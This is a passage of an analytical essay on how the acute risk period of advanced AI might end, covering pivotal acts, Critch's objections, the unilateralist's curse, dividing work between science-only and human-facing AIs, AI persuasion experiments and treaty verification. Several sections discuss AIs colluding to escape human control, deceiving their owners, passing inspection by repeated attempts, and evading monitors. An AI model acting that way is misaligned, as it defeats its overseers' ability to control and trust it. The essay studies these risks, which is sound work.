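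But Smith and Wagner also concluded that nobody could keep so many flights secret. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the planes have to keep flying. If they stopped after several decades, most of the warming they had held back would return quickly. Whoever started would therefore need airfields, suppliers and political tolerance for generations, and a hostile country could interfere at any point during that time.

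Stardust, a company founded in 2023 by former Israeli government scientists, wants to supply the technology. It raised $60 million in October 2025, for a total of $75 million, and is developing its own particle to replace sulphur. It says it will deploy only at the request of governments. Critics object to a company with investors and patents profiting from control of the world's climate.

Opposition has stopped much smaller projects. In 2021 Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. In January 2023 Mexico said it would ban solar geoengineering after an American start-up launched balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide there. By the start of 2026 Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana had banned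 solar geoengineering, partly because many voters believe that aircraft already spray them with chemicals. African environment ministers have called for an international agreement against its use. Britain's research agency ARIA, however, has committed about £57 million to studying it, including through small outdoor experiments.

These technologies need approval from far fewer people than a vaccine does, but any one of those people can stop deployment by refusing. Objections were weakest when the action was narrow and easy to reverse, as with the web shells, and strongest when it would change something everyone shares. An action that stopped everyone in the world from building dangerous AI would face the strongest objections.

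### Why one AI project might have to act

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky made the best-known case that the leading AI project has to carry out a pivotal act, one that keeps the others from ever building an AI that kills everyone. The chips that AI needs are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the largest companies all hold back, smaller ones eventually catch up, unless progress in both chips and software halts worldwide. He argues that building a weak and harmless AI doesn't help, because it leaves everyone else free to build a strong one.

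His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips on which companies train AI. He does not propose doing this, because microscopic machines would have to find and destroy the chips in an extremely complicated environment, and an AI that could run them would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take. He also expects every act that would work to be politically unacceptable to mention, so he chose one he can honestly say he doesn't advocate.

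He thinks nobody has found an act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform and that people couldn't already perform without it, because no such act exists. Other powerful actors don't want to be stopped, and overcoming them takes abilities that are themselves dangerous.

Burning the GPUs would at first avoid the adoption gap completely, since no owner would have to agree, but chip factories could make more. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years, because the definition requires a lasting difference. One commenter answers that a delay can count if somebody has a second plan for using the time. The project could try to solve the remaining safety problems before the factories recovered, which is largely scientific work. Or it could try to keep the factories closed, which would require inspectors, police and government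 cooperation.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who once worked at MIRI, thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he considers a laboratory that intends to use AGI to shut down its competitors by force, for instance by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening them. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would avoid working with it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it ever got AGI, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it.

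Staff also change jobs, so competitors would find out. They would fear an attack on their property and perhaps on themselves, so they would race harder to get AGI first. Critch adds that using AGI for the attack is dangerous because the AI might be deceiving its owners.

He accepts that AGI could kill everyone and that the world can't let unsafe projects continue indefinitely, but he denies that the first laboratory to succeed must therefore stop the others itself. Well before AGI, he argues, that laboratory will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. He even wants humanity to develop ways of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI laboratories to plan or build them.

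In his sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, and each country would install its own. Critch argues that this is safer than one laboratory's plan because the change happens piece by piece, and more practical because it doesn't keep alarming everyone else, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

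### Is a shared process less frightening?

Yudkowsky replied under the sequel that a plan can easily sound less scary when it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, because building a network that can destroy computers in every country is drastic no matter how many governments share the work.

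It might also fail technically. According to another commenter, an imprecise detector of rogue AI will shut down ordinary computers if it acts quickly and can let a rogue AI slip past if it acts slowly. A precise detector would need frequent updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and each update gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it. A science-only AI could work on this problem, but not on the treaty that would put emitters in Russia and China.

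Several replies to Critch's first essay are based on pessimism about governments. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", one commenter wrote. In the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* on LessWrong, another objected that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without arguing that they are worse than the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that such an act requires preparation, so anyone weighing it has to count the years of fear the preparations would cause.

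Defenders of pivotal acts also question what "safer" means. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. One commenter fears the same mistake with AI. Extra approvals would make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but might slow it so much that a careless one finishes first. This argument depends heavily on Yudkowsky's time limit. If the careful project has ten years to spare, it has time to get the approvals.

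One critic of pivotal acts compares AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection and rarely with one heroic intervention. One reply is that AGI may be an exception, and that many helpful measures together may not end the acute risk period. Both views could be right, because a set of small measures might be enough if someone checked that together they left no gaps.

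A commenter on Critch's first essay suggests treating the choice between technical and political ability as a matter of degree. Unlimited ability in one would remove the need for the other, but every realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan that is weaker in one needs more of the other. He adds that people can prepare politically, as a vaccine maker could have done before 2020 by getting to know the regulators and designing emergency trials. On this view, a science-only AI reduces how much persuasion its operators have to do, but possibly not by enough.

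### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every project meant well, letting each decide alone would cause trouble. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the action. If it is actually harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of thinking it good, then the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

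P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors and a 10 per cent chance of error each, P is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

| Number of actors | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits in 1859, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants stripped huge areas of farmland. In AI, the most optimistic actor would be the laboratory that most overestimates how safe its own system is. If Yudkowsky is right that more and more projects will reach AGI, the risk will grow because more laboratories will be able to make this mistake.

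Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence, though they may still disagree. Each can assume that it is probably the most optimistic of the group and require a larger expected benefit before acting. Or they can vote and obey the result. If ten actors are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that more than half are wrong is about 1 in 7,000, assuming their errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, voting won't help because they may all be wrong.

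The curse also applies to Critch's process. If a good action needs all ten parties to agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A process can avoid this if each party's contribution helps even when others refuse, as more secure software does. A worldwide halt to dangerous AI is more like DNA screening, where one seller who refuses can undo much of the benefit.

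*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that fear of punishment, loss of funding and the wish to agree with friends already discourage people from acting alone. It argues that a rule of conformity would slow progress further, and credits lone actors such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler with great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour unilateral action overall, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would have kept hidden. But these people mostly defied institutions that were doing harm, and a mistake by one of them would not have ended the world.

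The FBI's operation suggests a compromise between acting alone and asking everyone. Suppose each of the ten actors must first convince an independent judge who, like the actor, wrongly approves harmful actions 10 per cent of the time. Each actor's chance of wrongly going ahead falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so falls from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. However, judges will sometimes block good actions. The protection also depends on the judge's errors being independent of the actor's, and an AI with human models could undermine that independence, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example.

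## Can a human-facing AI handle deployment safely?

A science-only AI could write the technical part of a licence application, but it would be a poor choice for dealing with a judge or a worried town council. One proposal is for the science-only AI to produce the designs and for an intermediary that understands people to take them through testing, approval, scale-up and uptake.

The intermediary could be people, who would add no new AI risk but would work at their usual pace. It could also be a human-facing AI about as capable as the best systems of 2026, under human supervision. A human-facing AI as capable as the designer would save the most time, but it would bring back the combination of abilities that a science-only AI is supposed to avoid.

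### Which tasks need a model of people?

Much of the work of deployment needs only a crude picture of the person at the other end:

| Task | Most of the work | The part that needs a deep model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory filings | Technical analysis in a format the regulator publishes | Guessing an objection that a reviewer hasn't written down |
| Procurement | Comparing prices, specifications and delivery dates | Judging whether a supplier will keep its promises |
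| Negotiation | Calculating what each side can afford | Finding out what the other side would accept but won't admit |
| Public communication | Explaining a result accurately | Changing the mind of someone who distrusts the speaker |

The parts of deployment that need deep models of people may be a small share of the work but still determine whether a project survives. NuScale, for example, didn't have enough buyers in Utah, and better paperwork wouldn't have changed that.

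### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants by asking people what they thought before and after a conversation. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

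The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
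|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

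The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

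This complicates the case for leaving out models of people. If an AI can persuade people by giving them a large number of facts, a science-only AI that writes fluently might be quite persuasive without understanding anyone. But limiting how much and how fast a human-facing AI writes is an easy way to make it less persuasive.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were strangers who had agreed to chat for a survey, and experienced negotiators might do better than debaters. A nuclear regulator's engineers check claims for many months, so a quick change of opinion in a chat is weak evidence of how an AI would fare with them.

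### Does dividing the work reduce the danger?

The main objection is that delegation undoes the benefit. The pair is at least as dangerous as its more dangerous member, and the human-facing AI now has access to designs it could never have produced. A manipulative AI that might talk people out of their savings on its own could, with help from a brilliant biologist, talk a laboratory into making a dangerous virus.

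Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think that an AI with no expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its own field. But they warn that several such AIs with complementary skills might collude. That description fits a pair of AIs well if one designs, the other persuades, and neither can do the other's job.

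Supporters of the division can reply that deployment may need only modest ability, since people already get drugs approved and reactors financed without superhuman social skills. Developers could therefore keep knowledge of people out of the strong AI, use a weak AI to deal with people, and have human staff decide which designs pass between the two.

Let a be the chance that the designer causes a catastrophe and b the chance that the human-facing AI does. If either failure is enough, and the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is:

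P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one general AI doing both jobs would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The divided system compares as follows:

| | b = 1% | b = 5% | b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| a = 5% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| a = 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28.0% |

Every combination in the last column is worse than the general AI. If the human-facing AI is as risky as a general one, adding a designer can only increase the total risk. With a at 5 per cent, b has to stay below about 16 per cent for the division to be safer. This is a strong argument against an intermediary as capable as the designer, because a very capable AI that also understands people is already close to being a general AI.

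The table seems to favour using people alone, since their b would be small. But slow deployment has its own risk. Let c be the chance that someone else builds a catastrophic AI before the design takes effect, so that the total becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). With a at 5 per cent and invented values for the rest:

| Who handles deployment | b | c | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1% | 30% | 34% |
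| Human-facing AI of today's strength | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Human-facing AI as capable as the designer | 20% | 10% | 32% |
| One general AI, with no separate designer | 20% | 10% | 28% |

Here the intermediary with today's strength beats people alone but only ties with the general AI. If it saved no time, its total would rise to 37 per cent and people alone would be the better choice. A weak intermediary is therefore worth its risk only if it speeds up deployment noticeably, and regulators who insist on a year of trial data may prevent that.

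### When the failures are linked

The two AIs might not fail independently, because one company could train both with the same methods and check both with the same flawed safety test. Suppose a and b are both 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one AI fails is 9.8 per cent and the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, both chances are 5 per cent.

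If either AI's failure alone can cause a catastrophe, the link between their failures roughly halves the risk. But the link makes the risk 20 times higher if a catastrophe requires both to fail, for instance because the designer has to supply a weapon and the human-facing AI has to recruit someone to build it. Dividing the work between two AIs is attractive largely because many catastrophes should require both failures. Developers who want that protection need separate training data, separate tests and preferably separate teams for the two AIs.

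The value of b also depends on what the human-facing AI controls. A model that behaves well while it sells software may behave differently when it has the plans for a self-replicating machine. Its owners could learn little about that risk from months of safe sales.

Researchers disagree about whether AIs would collude against people. Bengio and colleagues argue that two capable agents will do so whenever it helps both reach their goals, even if nobody programmed them to. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that collusion would require peculiar and fragile conditions, and that people can use AIs to criticise each other's plans. A science-only AI should be bad at colluding with the human-facing AI, because it would have to recognise that AI as something with goals. But this holds only if its developers keep it from modelling other AIs, not just people.

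### What the designer learns from rejections

Even an honest intermediary has to tell the designer what to make and what went wrong with the last version, and each message can carry information about people. A plain rejection reveals little, but a regulator's long letter of objections shows what its staff notice, fear and overlook.

The designer doesn't need to understand these messages to benefit from them. In the earlier transit example, one bad design in ten passed inspection when the AI knew nothing about the inspectors. If such an AI submits 20 different bad designs, each with an independent one in ten chance of passing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats the pressure from repeated attempts as fairly weak because people have to debug the system between them. A human-facing AI that relays feedback in minutes would remove much of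 that protection.

One safeguard is to turn complaints into physical requirements. When the mother in Gawande's story refused to hold her baby against her skin because she was cold, the intermediary could have asked for a wrap that keeps two people warm in a room at 10°C. The designer would learn about heat loss but almost nothing about mothers. Developers could also limit the number of attempts, start each project with a fresh copy of the designer, and have a person read every request, since a short list of requirements is much easier to check than the conversations behind it.

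However, *Thoughts on Human Models* recommends leaving this translation to people or to systems without human models. A human-facing AI is neither, and its sense of what pleases reviewers could influence the requirements it writes. Other objections can't be translated into technical requirements. If a council distrusts the company that owns the reactor, the intermediary has nothing useful to tell the designer and should not pass the complaint on.

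### Drexler's AI services

Drexler proposes dividing the work differently, among a large collection of AI systems that each have a limited task and together can do whatever people might want from a general AI. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". In the design service he describes, one component talks with the client and turns words and sketches into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.

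This resembles a science-only AI with an interpreter in front of it, except that Drexler wants the system to predict what people would approve of, so that it can drop designs they would obviously hate and ask about the doubtful ones. He expects safety to come from limited tasks and human oversight. He regards oversight as part of the job, because the purpose of a design is to give people what they want.

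He also suggests a way to get honest advice from a very capable AI. Suppose plan X is worth 10 if the client accepts it, and the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting. Plan Y is worth 8 and has a 90 per cent chance. An AI trained to get results will either recommend Y, which has an expected value of 7.2 against 5 for X, or exaggerate the merits of X. If it is trained only on how well a plan works once accepted, it will recommend X and gain nothing by exaggerating.

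This would suit the designer but not an intermediary whose job is to win acceptance, since removing the reward for acceptance removes the job. At most, the intermediary could explain the options and leave the client to choose. Drexler worries that competition will favour systems with appealing messages over those with good advice. He also notes that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns from basic AI research and often need a lot of human involvement.

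### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would understand people but not pursue goals. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system could study how people deceive one another and predict what a liar would do, without trying to bring about any outcome of its own.

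"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world. A science-only AI limits intelligence by leaving out one subject. The Scientist AI has no goals and can act only by answering questions, so it could supervise a human-facing AI. Before the human-facing AI sends a message to a regulator, for example, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the message will mislead, and block it if that chance is above a set limit. To do this reliably, the Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable as the AI it supervises.

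Using the Scientist AI to run deployment would be riskier. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. A company that asks "What should we send the regulator next?", sends it, and reports the reply back to the AI has built roughly this kind of agent. Having a person read each answer and sometimes refuse to act on it makes the process safer but slower.

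### Does ignorance of people cost useful oversight?

A designer without human models may be harder to supervise. Scott Garrabrant discussed this problem with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a conversation published in 2021. Developers can judge an AI by its results alone, such as whether a proof is valid, or also by how it reached them. If they judge its reasoning, they can catch a bad method before it produces a bad result, but their feedback also gives the AI information about how people think.

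Garrabrant accepted that, without this feedback, an AI that learns to reason by trial and error may develop strange methods that nobody understands. But he thought developers had a better chance of detecting whether an AI is thinking about people at all than of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A complete ban on such thoughts would therefore be easier to enforce than a partial one. He claimed only that a designer without human models had different risks that deserved more study, not that it was clearly safer.

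Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought an approach that used it was far more likely to work. He agreed that a science-only AI might be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people. He worried more about a vastly smarter one, because if it wanted resources, it could quickly learn about the humans who controlled them.

They largely agreed that the downside of human feedback depends on the task. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people as it would otherwise have, but give a sales AI only about 1 per cent more. His numbers were made up for illustration, but the contrast supports dividing the work. Developers could supervise the human-facing AI's reasoning as closely as they like, since it has to know about people anyway. They could judge the designer mainly by results that a proof checker or a laboratory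 can test.

### Starting from AI that already knows people

The leading AI systems of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of human writing and already model people. They are also strong at technical work. Mythos Preview, for example, found software flaws. A human-facing AI "of today's strength" is therefore not very weak. To make a weak one, developers might have to use a smaller model, take away its tools or slow down its replies.

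The designer would be harder to obtain. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that training in a computer-generated world would be less likely to give an AI models of humans than training on human text and video. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general AI without goals to write training data for a narrow one, in a field chosen to exclude persuasion and hacking. This could be quicker than starting from scratch, but data written by an AI that knows about people may still contain traces of how people think.

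A divided system would also add to the risk from any general AI that companies keep running. If those general systems carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, a science-only AI with a 5 per cent chance raises the total to 24 per cent, even if people handle all of its deployment perfectly. To leave the world no worse off, its designs would have to reduce the risk from the general systems to about 16 per cent or less.

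## Which technical results could end the acute risk period?

A science-only AI could design thousands of useful things without reducing the risk from anyone else's AI. Neither a cure for cancer nor an oracle that only proves theorems meets Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act. Arbital's example of a result that might qualify is a behaviorist genie's brain scanner, which the genie uses to copy fifty researchers into computers and run the copies at 10,000 times ordinary human speed.

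At that speed, the copies would live through 27 years per calendar day and together do 500,000 person-years of work per calendar year. They could still fail to find a way to make a superintelligence safe, so the genie would not have saved the world by itself. But they would have time to check their work while little time passed for everyone else.

Yudkowsky judges a result by how different the world would be without it. A theorem prover would probably change little, because mathematics has many contributors and is only one of many things that help with AI safety. Fast copies of researchers could matter more, because nobody else would be producing them and their centuries of unhurried work could decide whether the first superintelligence is safe. He says MIRI would still make the theorem prover a priority if someone found a clever way to save the world with it.

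### Why a weak AI might not be enough

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons for Yudkowsky's later claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. One is that the AI couldn't practise the act itself. Developers can let an AI fail a million times at a harmless task, but they can't let it fail even a thousand times at destroying the world's AI chips, because people would notice. The AI would have to apply what it learned from safe tasks to a dangerous one it had never done, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too.

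An AI's abilities also generalize to related tasks. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. An AI with enough engineering ability to build a brain scanner may likewise be able to do things its developers never meant to teach it.

The genie doesn't contradict this claim, because Yudkowsky limited what it thinks about, not how powerful it is. Arbital calls it one of the few open candidates for an AI whose restrictions make it safer without making it useless. But an AI that could build such a scanner could probably also build a weapon.

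He argues that people could already do anything a weak AI could do, but he overlooks jobs that would take people twenty years. An AI that only speeds up ordinary engineering might finish them in five years, though it may not help against rivals who don't want to be stopped.

### Hubinger's two outcomes

Hubinger thought STEM AI's inventions, perhaps in protein folding or nanotechnology, could make its owners so rich and powerful that no rival could catch up. The owners could then spend heavily on making more general AI safe. But he thought STEM AI would be the only one of his eleven proposals that couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on it not modeling people. He also thought its inventions might make dangerous AI much easier to build without making it any safer.

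Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and a reliable way to make AI safe is twelve years away. A science-only AI designs much better chips, and its owners sell them to everyone. If the chips halve the time to dangerous AI and don't affect the time to the safe method, the safe method arrives seven years too late instead of two. If the owners also spend their profits on safety research and halve the time to the safe method, it still arrives a year late. If they can keep the chips from other AI developers and still pay for the research, it arrives four years early.

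The owners' choice of what to invent and sell therefore matters a great deal. A better solar panel, for example, could earn money while helping rivals train AI less directly than some other inventions would. Hubinger suggested concentrating on inventions that might help with alignment, such as brain emulation, though he wasn't sure this was possible or would help.

### Copying researchers

To copy a researcher, engineers have to record a brain in enough detail, work out which details matter and run the result on a computer. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human brain, containing some 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is over a million times larger, so scanning it the same way would produce more than a trillion gigabytes.

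A wiring map also leaves out much of how a brain works. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still can't fully simulate its behaviour. A science-only AI could help with the microscopes, the chemistry and the simulation. But somebody who knows the researcher would have to judge whether the copy still reasons as she did, because a copy that had become slightly overconfident might pursue a bad plan for centuries.

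Adoption looks easy at first because one project needs perhaps fifty volunteers and can replace any who refuse. Existing methods cut the brain into very thin slices, so the volunteers would probably have to donate their brains after death. A government could ban the work, but the project needs only one country that allows it.

Brain scans would be dangerous before the copies made from them worked. Arbital lists a complete, detailed brain scan as a possible existential catastrophe, because someone could use it to discover how the brain learns and build an AI on the same principles. Even if the copies found a way to make AI safe, every laboratory would have to use it, or someone would have to stop the laboratories that didn't.

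### Making people smarter

Arbital counts human intelligence enhancement as potentially pivotal only if the smartest enhanced people would be clearly smarter than anyone alive now. An expensive treatment that added 5 IQ points and didn't work reliably on people who are already very clever would not count. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case.

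Embryo selection falls well short of this. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The child would also need at least twenty years to become a researcher. Treating adults would be quicker, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Nobody knows how to change many of them at once in a living brain, or whether doing so would have much effect after the brain has finished growing.

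Raising the intelligence of a few hundred safety researchers might be enough to end the acute risk period, so the plan could work even if most people refused treatment. The researchers would still have to wait for trials, which could take more than ten years. A treatment on general sale would also reach people who want to build dangerous AI. It would reduce the risk only if people became more careful as they became smarter, or if safety research gained more from intelligence than other AI research did.

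### Checking an AI treaty

An agreement to stop dangerous AI needs new technology only if existing methods can't detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that states may not be able to reach an agreement at all unless they can check one another's compliance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written for MIRI. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

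The United States and China would have to join first. Scher and colleagues think if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose offering other governments security and access to AI for permitted uses, then using sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action against those that refuse.

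Refusal is easier to deal with because only a few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, another makes almost all advanced processors, and three make the special memory those processors need. Governments that control these companies could track new chips or halt production, but a country that refused to join could still use the chips it already had.

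### What technology does the treaty lack?

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, because inspectors could initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of further development, but that giving inspectors more access could often replace them:

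| What a treaty partner wants to know | What people could do now | Less intrusive technology | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Count them and install cameras | Chips that report their location | Owners might steal the secret key and fake the location |
| Whether they are training a banned model | Inspect the data centre continuously | Power sensors and network taps | Researchers have power measurements from an H200 and a schematic tap design |
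| Whether everyone approved a training run | Sign approvals and send inspectors | Chips that need several parties' digital approval | No prototype exists |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the second problem by measuring the current a chip draws, including when the chip's owner hides training inside other declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the network device, which would record the data moving into and out of a group of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the shared approval system and its unsolved problems, such as what happens when one country doesn't answer.

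*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, although they depend on how loyal the staff are. States could probably get around monitoring equipment until it improves substantially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers including several from China, also calls for more research and testing.

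Finding hidden chips may be the hardest technical problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a search by the research group Epoch AI located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it traced many more chips to their owners, so governments could locate a larger share. But satellites reliably find only facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, which is over 600 times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored building.

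The problem also grows each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three per year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods, which they expect would require monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. A science-only AI that kept improving such methods would make its own sensors less effective.

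### Would better sensors persuade anyone?

Better sensors could make a treaty easier to accept by revealing fewer secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives a Cold War example. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A better seismograph might have reduced the need for inspections, but each government would still have had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

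A science-only AI could design the chips, sensors and tamper-proof cases without understanding either government. Both sides would need to examine the designs before relying on them, since an American device could contain an American back door. Proofs that people can check would help, but only if the manufactured device matched the design.

Some opponents of AI arms control expect cheating even with verification. An essay from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control because it intends to break the rules while the United States obeys them. Good verification would make cheating easier to catch, but somebody would still have to punish it. Governments can also reach agreements without verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding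 they reached in November 2026.

### Protecting almost everyone from almost anyone

Broad defence would leave dangerous AI in existence but make its attacks less likely to succeed. Against an engineered virus, a vaccine has to reach most people. Let R be the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune, and E the share of infections the vaccine prevents. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case, which requires:

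share vaccinated > (1 − 1/R) / E

With R at 4 and E at 90 per cent, the required share is 0.75/0.9, or about 83 per cent:

| R | 90% effective vaccine | 75% effective vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 4 | 83% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | Not enough even if everyone accepts |

The formula assumes that people mix at random and that vaccinated people who escape infection don't pass it on. At 70 per cent coverage with the 90 per cent effective vaccine, each case causes about 1.5 others instead of 4, so the epidemic grows more slowly and infects fewer people. But stopping it would take the cooperation of billions of people, even though a single group could start it. A year after COVID-19 vaccination began, about 56 per cent of the world's people had received at least one dose.

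If cleaner air and masks halved R from 4 to 2, the required share would fall from 83 to 56 per cent, but millions of building owners would have to install the air-cleaning equipment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects defences such as far-UVC lamps and flexible vaccine systems to be adopted more slowly than the worst pandemics spread, so it also wants to restrict dangerous biological tools.

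Its outlook for cyber defence is more hopeful, because the abilities that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find and fix them quickly. But it predicts that slow government purchasing will still delay the rewriting of critical software. Attackers also choose their targets. If 1,000 organisations each had a 99 per cent chance of being secure, about ten would still be open to attack, which might be tolerable if they were all small businesses but not if one controlled a power grid.

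Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up in general. Even where defence eventually has the advantage, there may first be a period when attackers have an AI that can break systems nobody has secured yet. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that no one has prepared for.

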